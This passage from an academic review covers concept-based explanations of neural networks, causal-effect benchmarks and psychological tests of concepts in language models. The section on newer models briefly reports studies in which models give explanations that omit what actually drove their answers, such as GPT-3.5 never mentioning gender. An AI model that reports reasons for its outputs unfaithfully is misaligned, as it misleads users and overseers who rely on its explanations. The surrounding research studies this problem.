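Testing these estimates requires knowing the true effects. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, produced the first large collection of natural texts for this purpose. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing only the food, the service, the noise or the ambiance each time. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become a review with a friendly waiter. This gave 15,089 texts in all. Five other people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, most of them agreed that the text showed the intended change.

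To calculate the individual effect from such a pair, one runs a model on both reviews and subtracts one prediction from the other. When the food went from bad to good, the rating predicted by BERT, a language model trained for the task, rose by 1.90 stars on average. The ratings people gave rose by almost the same amount, 1.84. But when the service went from bad to good, BERT's prediction rose by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by only 0.98. An explanation of BERT based on how much diners care about service would therefore have understated the effect of service on BERT's predictions.

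Abraham and colleagues then compared published explanation methods with a very simple matching baseline, which finds another review that a classifier predicts has the desired combination of aspects and uses the difference in the model's output as the estimated effect. This baseline was the best overall at capturing the direction and size of the effects. Most methods, including TCAV, could not beat it on any measure, and an erasure method tied with it only on direction.

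The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, because matching used information that TCAV didn't have about the review's other aspects and which change to make. Still, someone who wants to know how better service would change a rating needs a method that can take that question as input.

A year later, on the same reviews, edits by language models gave more accurate estimates than matching. Gat and colleagues tested explanations of five models, measuring error as the distance between the estimated and true effects. ChatGPT, with a few examples in its prompt, had an average error of 0.30. A small model trained on the human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and picking a review at random from those with the desired value had an error of 0.66.

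They also proved that no method that uses only observed data can be guaranteed to rank changes of concept by the size of their causal effects, a property they call order-faithfulness. The proof adds a hidden common cause that leaves the observed data unchanged but reverses which of two concepts has the larger effect on some model. The method gives the same ranking in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

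The theorem also shows that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, but this half of the proof assumes that the approximate texts produce, on average, the same output as a real intervention would. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model's edits meet this condition.

### Texts written from a causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, test this condition with texts whose causes they control. They write a structural causal model for each of three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work, diagnosing a disease from a forum post, and judging a job applicant from a personal statement. The causal model produces a value for every concept, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of about 300 words. To make the texts more varied, they also give GPT-4o a template taken from the relevant kind of text and a few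 invented facts about the person.

One of their equations sets how long a nurse has worked. It multiplies an age code by 0.8, adds random noise, and rounds the result to a code for years of experience. Both codes run from 0 to 2. For a nurse in the youngest group, with age code 0 and noise of 0.3, the result rounds to 0, which means four to nine years of nursing. To find the effect of age, one changes the age code to 2 and keeps the noise at 0.3. This gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.9, which rounds to 2, or 20 to 25 years. Seniority depends on both age and experience, so the nurse may also become a manager.

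GPT-4o then writes the text again with the new values and the same template and personal facts. It always picks the most likely next word, because random choices could change the text in ways unrelated to age. The effect of age on a model is the difference between its outputs for the two texts.

Toker and colleagues explained five models this way. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. All five are well behind the newest models. The eight explanation methods were edits made by a language model (Gemini), five kinds of matching that differ in how they measure similarity, an erasure method called LEACE, and ConceptShap, which assigns credit to concept vectors.

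They scored the methods on error and ordering. The error is again a distance from the true effect. The ordering score is how often a method correctly identifies, for each possible prediction, which of two concept changes raises its probability more. Random answers would be right about half the time. The table leaves out ConceptShap, which doesn't explain single texts.

| Method | Error, all tasks | Correct ordering, all tasks | Error, disease task | Correct ordering, disease task |
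|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
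| Linear erasure (LEACE) | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method trains an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, to predict the task's labels, then matches texts whose vectors point in similar directions. Its lead depends heavily on the model it explains. For DeBERTa, its error was only 0.16, but the encoder was itself a version of DeBERTa trained on the same task. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, close to the next-best method's 0.52.

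Erasure did worse than every kind of matching. But Toker and colleagues could test erasure only on the disease task, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only on the three models they had trained. On that task, language-model edits had a slightly higher error and a worse ordering score than erasure.

ConceptShap only ranks concepts by importance across a whole dataset. Toker and colleagues list its top three concepts for two combinations of model and task, and only one of the three was correct each time. For the Qwen model that predicted violence, ConceptShap found gender but missed department and age. Other methods also made ranking mistakes, though matching with the trained encoder did best overall.

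### Why language-model edits led on one benchmark and not on the other

Toker and colleagues think the difference comes from how the reference texts were written. In CEBaB, people wrote them by changing a few words about the waiter and leaving the text about the lobster unchanged. A language model edits in much the same way, so its versions closely resemble the references. Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects.

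In the nurse example, a language model prompted to change the nurse's age to 50 might leave her with five years' experience, as a human editor might. It might instead give her more, but it has no information about how strongly age affects experience in the equations. Matching doesn't require that information, because the texts in the pool come from the same causal graph and the older nurses in them usually have more experience.

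The conclusion about CEBaB goes a little too far. Changing only the nurse's age is a sensible way to find the direct effect of age. LIBERTy measures the total effect, which also includes the effect age has through experience and seniority. A method can estimate one of these well and still estimate the other badly, and an employer checking for age discrimination may care more about the direct effect.

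The explanation also doesn't fit all of Toker and colleagues' results. They compared four prompts on the job-applicant task. If the edits failed because they left out the consequences of a change, a prompt that allowed for those consequences should have helped. But telling Gemini to keep every other concept fixed gave an error of 0.54 and an ordering score of 0.58, while letting mediators change gave 0.57 and 0.54. Toker and colleagues describe the second prompt as the best and use it for their main results, although the first did better on both measures. Perhaps Gemini predicted the consequences wrongly, which did more harm than ignoring them. No prompt came close to the best matching method, which had an error of 0.35 and an ordering score of 0.72.

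They argue that their causal graphs don't have to be true of real nurses or applicants, because an explanation only has to be right about the model. That is a good reason for using invented graphs in a benchmark, but the effect of age on a model's output still depends on the graph. If age had no influence on experience, changing age would alter less of the text, so the same model would show a different effect. The ranking of the methods might change too, and language-model edits would probably do better on a graph with few such links between concepts.

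LIBERTy can also show how strongly a model responds to each concept. When Toker and colleagues changed the gender of job applicants, GPT-4o's output moved by 0.21, compared with a true effect of 0.37 in the causal model. They suspect that GPT-4o's developers trained it to respond less to such traits. If so, the training didn't work in the workplace-violence task, where GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did, and more strongly than the causal model warranted.

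### Effects in newer language models

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and measuring causal effects is one way to check those explanations. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the man in 26% of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

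Matton and colleagues turn this into a score by correlating the effect of each concept with how often the explanations credit it. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the score to two small recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Each multiple-choice question included a hint that the user preferred one of the answers. The correlations were only 0.27 and 0.34. Luo and colleagues had picked questions on which the hint changed the model's answer, so these figures don't show how the models behave on ordinary questions.

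The remedy is to remove from the question everything that the first explanation didn't list as an influence, then ask the model again. The correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.92. This method makes the answer fit the explanation, so the new answer may differ from the model's first one.

Measures that don't involve intervening on the model are still a poor substitute for measuring causal effects. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a measure of concept overlap with the causal effect of the overlapping features. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than the base rate to have an above-average effect.

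In *Would this change your answer?*, the largest study of this kind, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent to design the interventions. They look for odd behaviour in a language model's replies to real users, then edit the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The old names had apparently suggested a range that the code didn't use.

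Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these experiments to test tools that read a model's activations. Another AI model saw a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the first model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although in earlier tests all three had helped uncover habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools did not include concept activation vectors, and the test did not allow interventions on the activations, so the results are not direct evidence about TCAV or erasure.

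One of the tools describes activations in ordinary words. Its descriptions almost always included both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour that followed. But when the concept caused the behaviour, the descriptions said so in only 0.6% of cases.

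## Whether neural networks have theory-like concepts

The experiments on causal effects test an explanation against the network's behaviour. But an explanation in terms of concepts also uses a human word, which readers understand in their own way.

Suppose a network has learned to recognise birds from photographs, and its direction for "bird" responds to feathery textures, beak shapes and sky. The direction predicts the network's output very well, including mistakes such as giving a painted wooden duck a high score and a plucked chicken a low one. But someone told only that the network "uses the concept of a bird" will expect the opposite in both cases.

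An explanation can be faithful to the model, to the human concept it is named after, or to both, and improving one kind of fidelity can reduce the other. For example, an analyst could add plucked chickens to the probe set until the direction better matched people's judgments about what counts as a bird. But if the network doesn't use the new direction, the explanation now describes the analyst's idea of a bird. It is usually safer to keep the original vector and rename it, perhaps to "feathers and beaks".

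Research on explanation often leaves it unclear which kind of fidelity matters. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) reviewed nine papers that connect the inside of a network to concepts people understand. They couldn't always tell whether the goal was to understand the network or the part of the world it models. One of the papers found that a network that recognised basketball relied more on the players' jerseys than on the ball. This finding helps someone checking the network, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what basketball is. The two goals conflict less in some medical work, where doctors and networks judge the same flat images. Another of the papers found that a network's concepts matched those dermatologists use for skin lesions.

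How much the two kinds of fidelity conflict depends on what networks represent. If a network's representation of "bird" included some idea of why birds have wings, an accurate account of the network would also be closer to the human concept.

### What a network can learn from labelled pictures

Holmberg and colleagues argue that image classifiers trained on labels do not have theory-like concepts. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: what to expect after seeing something, what would happen if one acted, and how things would have turned out if one had acted differently. Associations are enough to answer the first kind, but the other two require a causal model. Training on labelled pictures gives a network associations between pictures and labels, so in their view it can answer only the first kind.

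Holmberg and colleagues also compare the network with a scientific explanation, in which a theory justifies a model and the model explains facts about kinds of things and individual things. A trained classifier has the kinds, the individuals and the data, but no theory or model in this sense. None of the nine papers describes an attempt to connect a theory to the data. Holmberg and colleagues suggest that human experts or separate causal graphs should supply what is missing.

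If an analyst removes the bed from a picture and the network's answer changes from "bedroom" to "stable", the analyst has learned that the bed causally affects the network's answer. This does not show that the network has any causal knowledge about bedrooms.

Holmberg and colleagues reason from the training data and don't test what a network contains. Their argument is still convincing for a concept like "bird", because a network can match pictures with labels without representing what wings are for. It doesn't extend to networks trained on text, because text contains many statements about what causes what, and reports of what happened when people intervened.

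### Five tasks for a theory of word meaning

In 2021, networks that learned from text didn't seem to have gained much from those statements. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), Lake and Murphy compared human word meanings with the vectors of several language networks, including BERT and GPT-2. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist, and Medin had earlier argued that theories hold concepts together. Lake and Murphy concluded that the vectors modeled how similar people find words fairly well, but fell short in most other respects.

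In their account, a word points to a concept, which is connected to the rest of what a person knows. Suppose Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then adds that Fred is her dog. The listener understands at once because they know that dogs need feeding, walks and company, although Marjorie mentioned none of this.

Lake and Murphy listed five things that a representation of word meaning should help a speaker do:

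- describe a scene, or understand a description of it
- choose words that express one's own goals
- respond properly to instructions
- understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- change one's beliefs on being told something, such as that dolphins are mammals

The simplest vector methods represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, so an angry dog biting a sleeping snake came out the same as a sleeping dog biting an angry snake. BERT and GPT-2 took word order into account, but Lake and Murphy thought both models still relied too much on patterns in text and too little on perception, action and what speakers want.

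Their verdict is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 appeared too late for them to test, and later models can describe pictures, follow instructions and use a fact from earlier in a conversation. The second item on the list is harder to assess, because it is unclear whether a language model has goals of its own to express. Their more general point, that a system can model the similarity of words well without having the knowledge that connects them, still holds. Researchers have since looked for that knowledge in newer models by asking them questions that psychologists ask people.

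### Skunks, chickens and invented objects

*You are what you’re for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of essentialism in language models. It gave two early models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, stories from published experiments and counted how often their answers matched the human majority. On Keil's stories about altered animals and objects, GPT-3 matched the majority 49% of the time and BLOOM 42%. On two sets of stories about animals raised by another species, GPT-3 matched it only 19% and 7% of the time. GPT-3 did best, at 91%, on stories by Hampton's group in which the animal ended up looking and behaving like a new kind, so judging by appearances gave the majority's answer.

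Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories and gave them to a different version of GPT-3. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result still looks like a chicken, but it produces no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose made GPT-3 much more likely to say that it had become the new thing, by an estimated 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing its appearance added only 0.11. When the stories described what the thing was made of instead of its purpose, changing the material added 0.46 and changing the appearance added 0.26.

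The study did not test people on the new stories, but earlier experiments found that people also categorize things by purpose. If surgeons make a bee look like a spider but it still makes honey, people tend to say it is still a bee. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers had asked GPT-3 itself what each thing was for, so its answers may only reflect a strong association between chickens and eggs. In GPT-3's favour, the stories described appearance by naming the animal ("looked like a chicken"), which should have helped a system that only matched words. GPT-3 did more than match words, but it may not have treated purpose as a hidden cause.

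GPT-4 did better on Keil's own examples, although the evidence is a single answer to each. In an appendix to *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) report that it judged the altered raccoon to be still a raccoon, because of its genes, and the altered coffeepot to be a bird feeder, as older children and adults do. But GPT-4 judged Rips's three-inch round object to be a quarter, perhaps an "oversized novelty quarter", whereas people tend to choose the pizza. Han and colleagues warn that such questions have probably appeared in training data, though GPT-4 can't have copied its answer about the quarter from Rips's finding.

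No one seems to have systematically run this kind of test on the language models of 2025 and 2026. A recent experiment with pictures addresses part of the same question. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) created 90 objects, from ordinary chairs to a cross between a boar and a toaster, and gave each an invented name. They then altered the pictures step by step. Five models that accept images, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash, rated whether the original and the altered object could share the name. Thirty people made 2,400 such judgments.

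People and models were both less likely to keep using an object's name after its shape changed than after its texture changed, but the models often kept using the name for objects that people rejected. This might resemble essentialism, which also holds that a thing can change a lot and stay what it is, or it might equally mean that the models are less sensitive to the changes. The results fit both readings because Tür and colleagues didn't tell the models where the objects came from or what they were for.

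### What is true of airplanes because they are airplanes

The sentences "Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes have passengers" are both true, but only the first seems to follow from what an airplane is. Some psychologists think people can't learn this distinction from associations, because the sentences have the same form and both properties are common.

Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested this with 208 such statements in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*. They asked 84 people to rate each statement from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), with and without a phrase such as "because they are airplanes". Adding the phrase lowered the rating for wings only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

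Hu and colleagues tested six older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, by comparing the vector for "airplanes" with the vectors for "have wings" and "have passengers". The vectors were closer for properties like "have wings", but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property was, so the vectors had mostly captured frequency.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the statements directly, as people had. After the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two types of property, while GPT-4's separated them clearly. Across items, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4. Hu and colleagues take this as proof that a system can, in principle, learn a sophisticated causal model of things and their properties from language alone.

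The comparison between the older models and the GPT models is hard to interpret because the method changed along with the model. The researchers measured the angle between two vectors for BERT but used the output of the whole network for GPT-4. BERT may have held information about how wings relate to being an airplane that this angle doesn't show, just as the canary's vector in Rogers and McClelland's network doesn't show that canaries fly. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is better evidence, since both answered the same questions. Even so, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out that agreement with people doesn't establish that a model reached its judgments in the same way. The paper also tests whether shifting the models' internal states changes their judgments as predicted.

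### Causes, effects and rule-following

No published study appears to have tested whether language models give causes more weight than effects, as people did with roobans, or asked the models to rate Rehder's Lake Victoria Shrimp.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) comes close to testing whether neural networks have theory-like concepts. It uses a psychological theory called HIPE, which ranks the factors that determine whether something counts as a mop, a pencil or a whistle. GPT-4's answers followed the predicted ranking closely, as people's do. GPT-3's did not, even in several variations of the experiment. But the questions came from a psychology paper published in 2004 and may have been in both models' training data.

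Rehder has since tested language models on a different causal task. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students. Each problem was a story about the economy, the weather or society in which one effect had two independent causes. The models and students judged how likely one of the causes or the effect was, given information about the others.

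In an invented example, drought and a fungus can each make a plant wilt. Half of all plants suffer from drought and half have the fungus, independently. Each cause makes a plant wilt with probability 0.8, and the background rate of wilting is 0.1. If a plant has wilted and has no fungus, a good reasoner would put the probability of drought at 0.82/(0.82 + 0.1), or about 0.89. If it has the fungus, the probability of drought falls to 0.964/(0.964 + 0.82), or about 0.54, because the fungus already explains the wilting. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away".

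The students' estimates dropped by only about 0.1 in such cases, and most models' dropped by more. The students also tended to let information about one cause affect their belief in the other before they knew anything about the effect, although they had read that the causes were independent. Most of the models avoided this mistake. They relied more strictly than people did on the causes they had read about, and allowed less for unmentioned causes. Dettki and colleagues note that they gave no instructions on whether to consider unmentioned causes, which may account for part of the difference.

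If language models apply the same strictness to categories, Rehder's theory predicts that they should be even more sensitive than his students were to whether an animal's features make sense together. Nobody seems to have tested this. In the example of birds' wings and flight, raising the strength of the link to 0.98 and lowering the background rate to 0.02 reduces the likelihood of wings without flight from 0.192 to 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.016, and increases the likelihood of neither feature from 0.160 to 0.196. An animal with neither feature would then fit the category about twelve times as well as one with wings that can't fly.

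### From one animal to another

When people infer whether sparrows share an unfamiliar property of robins, they rely partly on similarity and partly on what they know about the categories. Han and colleagues tested eleven known patterns in such judgments, using 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. They asked 120 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which argument in a pair was stronger.

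GPT-4's judgments mostly matched people's, and GPT-3.5's often didn't. The main exception for GPT-4 was a pattern in which more evidence makes an argument weaker. If flies have a property, people think bees may well have it too. They become less confident about bees when they learn that orangutans also have the property, because it no longer looks specific to insects. GPT-4 tended to count the orangutans as extra support.

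A few further examples bear more directly on theories, though Han and colleagues call this evidence little more than anecdotal. GPT-4 judged that a property was more likely to pass from carrots to rabbits than from rabbits to carrots, and gave the causal explanation that rabbits eat carrots. People make the same judgment. But GPT-4 also judged that German shepherds are more likely to be able to bite through wire if Dobermanns can than if poodles can. People judge the reverse, presumably because a German shepherd should be able to bite through anything that a weaker dog can. GPT-4 relied on overall similarity in all four examples where the particular property should have overridden it.

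GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer ones may well answer differently. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) studies this kind of inference in models that accept pictures. It first checks that a model can recognise the animal and interpret "all" and "some" correctly, because a failure at either could cause a wrong answer regardless of how the model reasons about bears.

### Defining a concept and using it

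If a person's theory of a concept guides both how they define it and how they use it, their definitions and uses should mostly agree. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models for this consistency on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But every model did much worse, in every domain, when it had to use a concept it had just defined correctly.

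People often have the opposite problem and can use things, such as zippers, that they can't explain. When a student recites the quadratic formula, we usually wait to see them apply it a few times before we believe they understand it. The results suggest that the same caution makes sense for language models, and that a good definition from a model is weak evidence of a theory behind it.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) supports the same view with newer evidence. It finds that models have extensive knowledge of technical terms and can detect when someone uses one in the wrong context. They are less reliable at judging definitions. They miss gaps in incomplete definitions and sometimes reject correct ones because they connect the terms wrongly. The paper concludes that models have only a superficial grasp of how concepts relate,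 which is the knowledge that a naive theory should provide. The researchers arrived at this explanation after their original one failed, so it still needs a test on new data.

These failures don't show that the models lack theories altogether. On Piantadosi and colleagues' view, one function produces a definition from a concept vector, and other functions use the same vector for other tasks. A network could store the right relations and still have a poor function for one of the tasks.

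### Whether the answers only repeat human text

Even when language models answer correctly, they may be repeating what people say about raccoons without having any theory of animals, since they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including psychology papers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the more general claim that, for objects and minds, language models have "only correlations between how such ideas tend to be discussed in text".

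One reply is that people also learn many of their theories from words. Lin and Murphy's participants learned what the loop on a tuk was for only by reading about it. The relevant test is whether a learner can apply the knowledge to new cases, which researchers can write.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed problems from scratch in which the usual tool is missing and an unlikely object has to replace it, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. People chose correctly 85.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 38.7%, and GPT-4o 85.0% when it reasoned step by step. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares published stories about rule-breaking with newly written ones. On the new stories, people and models both relied slightly less on the literal wording of the rule. Memorised answers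 to the old stories would not explain why the models shifted in the same direction as people.

Dettki and colleagues also replaced the names of causes and effects with random ten-character strings. No training text can contain the answer to a question about whether "u8jzPde0Ig" causes "epfJBd0Kh8". Some models became less consistent, but Gemini-2.5-pro reasoned in almost the same way as it did with the original stories. No people took this version, so there is no human score for comparison. Gemini's result is still strong evidence that some language models can apply general causal principles to unfamiliar material, and it is hard to explain if they have only learned correlations from text.

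But these problems state the causal links in the question, so a correct answer shows only that the model can use a theory it is given. Its own concept of a bird might still contain no theory. Questions about familiar animals concern the model's own concepts, but the answers may have been in its training data. A better test would describe an invented animal, mention that surgeons have altered its appearance and ask what its young will look like, without giving any information about causes. That would be close to Asplin's question about the hoatzin.

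## Whether a set of examples can fix a concept

Asplin's question about the hoatzin works because surgery separates a bird's looks from its ancestry, which normally go together. The probe set behind a concept vector rarely includes cases like that. A vector for "dog" represents whatever distinguishes the dogs in its probe set from the other examples, and the dogs share many traits, including fur and having dogs for parents. If none of the other examples has either of these two traits, both sort the set perfectly, so a classifier trained on it can't show which one the concept of a dog depends on.

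Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The examples alone therefore cannot fix the concept, and supporters of the knowledge-based view think people often use explanatory knowledge to select one.

An enormous number of concepts can fit the same set of examples. If ten yes-or-no features describe every possible animal, there are 2^10, or 1,024, kinds. A probe set that covers 60 of them leaves 964 unlabelled. Each of these could belong to the category or not, so 2^964 categories, a number with 291 digits, agree with every example.

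A linear classifier allows far fewer options, because its boundary has to be flat. But a layer often has many more units than the probe set has pictures. With 60 pictures and 4,096 units, an analyst could tilt the vector in at least 4,036 independent directions without changing the score of any picture in the set. Training selects one vector, usually by a criterion that favors small weights and is unrelated to dogs.

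The network's earlier training also helps select an answer. It has made some differences between pictures large and others tiny, and a preference for small weights favours the large ones. So a learner can get from examples to a single answer without any explanatory knowledge. This is a good reply to the claim that only a theory could do this, but the largest difference in the network may not be the one the analyst had in mind.

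### Things to save from a fire

A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the example of children, cats, jewellery, money, documents and pictures. They seem unrelated until a house catches fire, when they are all things to save.

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people put together to achieve a goal. These categories don't group things by the features that usually occur together. A dog has much more in common with a wolf than with a stereo, but the dog and the stereo are both things to save from a fire, and the wolf isn't. The same thing can also belong to any number of categories. An apple is a fruit, something to take on a picnic and something that could fall on your head.

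In one of Barsalou's experiments, 24 students looked at sets of four items and tried to name a category that covered all four. Some sets came from goal-based categories, such as things that conquerors take as plunder. Half the students first read a short story that described someone with a relevant goal but didn't name the category. Six judges judged how many different concepts the answers expressed. For a typical goal-based set, 12 answers expressed almost six concepts without the story and just over two with it.

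The students agreed almost perfectly about fruit, birds and sports without being given a story, so four examples are sometimes enough to fix a concept. But they were recognising categories they already knew well rather than learning new ones. Barsalou attributes their agreement to each item bringing the familiar category to mind. The students also found a label for 31% of the sets he had designed to have nothing in common, much as the CAV procedure returns a vector for two random sets of pictures.

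Some members of a goal-based category are better examples than others, just as some birds are better examples of birds. Barsalou thinks people judge this by how similar each item is to their concept of the category. If so, similarity still matters, but only once the goal has determined what to compare. This is compatible with Piantadosi and colleagues' suggestion that the concept "items you'd take from your home in a fire" is a vector. But it is much harder to see how anyone could learn that vector from photographs of a child, a cat and a necklace, because these could equally well be examples of "things found indoors".

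### The same drawings under different labels

Barsalou's stories helped people find a category. Wisniewski and Medin (1994), in *On the Interaction of Theory and Data in Concept-Learning*, tested whether people's beliefs about a category also change what they learn from its examples. In two experiments, people learned to distinguish categories of children's drawings. Some people saw meaningful category labels, such as drawings "done by creative children", and others saw neutral ones.

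The labels greatly changed what people looked for in the drawings. With neutral labels, people looked for simple features that distinguished the two groups. With meaningful labels, they started from an idea of what the children described would draw and searched the pictures for evidence of it. Suppose a drawing shows a man with six buttons and a patterned hat. Someone comparing two unnamed groups might note the buttons. Someone looking for creativity might count both the buttons and the hat as "unusual detail", a feature that does not correspond to any single mark on the paper.

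*The development of features in children and adults* (2023) cites Wisniewski and Medin's work as evidence that people see different features in the same material depending on what they know about its source. The drawings also affected people's theories. Wisniewski and Medin concluded that adding prior knowledge to a statistical model of learning as a separate part isn't enough.

The CAV procedure doesn't allow this kind of learning, because the network receives only the pictures. If the analyst renames a probe set from "creative" to "group 1", the vector doesn't change. This limit comes from the procedure, and a network that accepts both text and pictures could take the label as input and respond to the drawings differently.

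### How the vector changes with the probe set

The pictures that don't show the concept matter as much as those that do. In an example with invented numbers, a layer has one unit that responds to animals and another that responds to dog-like faces. A dog's activation is (1, 1), a cat's is (1, 0) and a teapot's is (0, 0). If the analyst subtracts the average for teapots from the average for dogs, the vector for "dog" is (1, 1), and a cat gets half a dog's score on it. If the analyst keeps the same pictures of dogs but uses cats as the negative examples, the vector is (0, 1) and a cat scores zero.

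Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant in a network that diagnoses melanoma. In their experiments with computer-generated pictures, when all the positive examples had stripes on the left, the vector could represent "stripes on the left" instead of "striped". Analysts usually name a vector after its probe set, and so assume that the name describes everything the vector represents.

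Nicolson and colleagues credit earlier work, by Vikram Ramaswamy's group among others, with showing that concept-based explanations are sensitive to the probe set. They make use of this sensitivity rather than concluding that people should stop using CAVs. With separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right, an analyst can check whether a network treats stripes the same way wherever they appear. But this works only because the analyst knows how the two probe sets differ.

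### Averages in place of classifiers

Some errors come from the classifier rather than the examples. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the direction that best separates two sets of pictures may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

Suppose that adding stripes to a picture raises a layer's first unit by 1, and that a picture's brightness b raises both units by b. Striped pictures then have activations of (1 + b, b) and plain ones (b, b). The first unit alone can't reliably separate them, because it can be higher for a bright plain picture than for a dark striped one. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones. A classifier will therefore tend towards the direction (1, −1), although adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0), which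 is 45 degrees away.

Pahde and colleagues instead use the difference between the two averages, which they call a pattern-based CAV. Schnoor and colleagues also describe this calculation. If striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average, the calculation gives (1, 0).

To test the method, they added concepts to three sets of pictures, for example by putting timestamps on photographs of skin. This let them make pairs of pictures with and without the concept, and use the change in activation as the true direction. In every layer they compared, the pattern-based CAV was closer to this direction than the classifier's CAV, although the classifier's CAV separated the pictures better.

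They also used the vectors to train networks to ignore the timestamps. In one network, the pattern-based CAV reduced the timestamps' share of the evidence behind its predictions from 62% to 26%, while classifiers reduced it only to between 54% and 60%. In two other networks, the pattern-based CAV lowered the share by just two or three percentage points.

Averaging removes a distraction only if it is unrelated to the concept, and Pahde and colleagues' proof assumes this. If the striped pictures are brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes stripes with brightness. When every dog in the probe set has both fur and dog parents, those features are as closely related as two features can be. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

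### A probe set with four cells

An analyst can deal with much of this by choosing better examples. For example, if looks and parentage always go together in the probe set, the analyst can add animals in which they don't.

| | Dogs for parents | Other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a dog | A spaniel | A fox that surgeons have altered to look like a spaniel |
| Doesn't look like a dog | A chow chow dyed and clipped to look like a panda | A parrot |

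Suppose for now that a layer has one unit for looking like a dog and one for having dog parents. The spaniel's activation is (1, 1), the fox's (1, 0), the chow chow's (0, 1) and the parrot's (0, 0). An ordinary probe set contains only animals like the spaniel and the parrot, and subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's gives the vector (1, 1). If the set instead contains equal numbers of all four kinds of animal, the vector depends on which ones the analyst counts as dogs.

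| Animals that count as dogs | Average of the dogs | Average of the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that look like dogs | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Those with dogs for parents | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Those with both features | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Those with either feature | (0.67, 0.67) | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) |

The new examples narrow the choice considerably, since looks and parentage now give perpendicular vectors. But "both" and "either" still give the same vector. A classifier could distinguish them by setting a higher threshold for "both", but a CAV is only a direction, so it doesn't include the threshold. Pazzani's balloon experiment showed that prior knowledge can decide which of these two kinds of rule people find easier to learn.

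To fill in the first column, the analyst also has to decide whether the altered fox is a dog. Keil asked the same question about the raccoon, and the analyst can't answer it from the four animals alone. A seven-year-old and an adult could label them differently and get different vectors.

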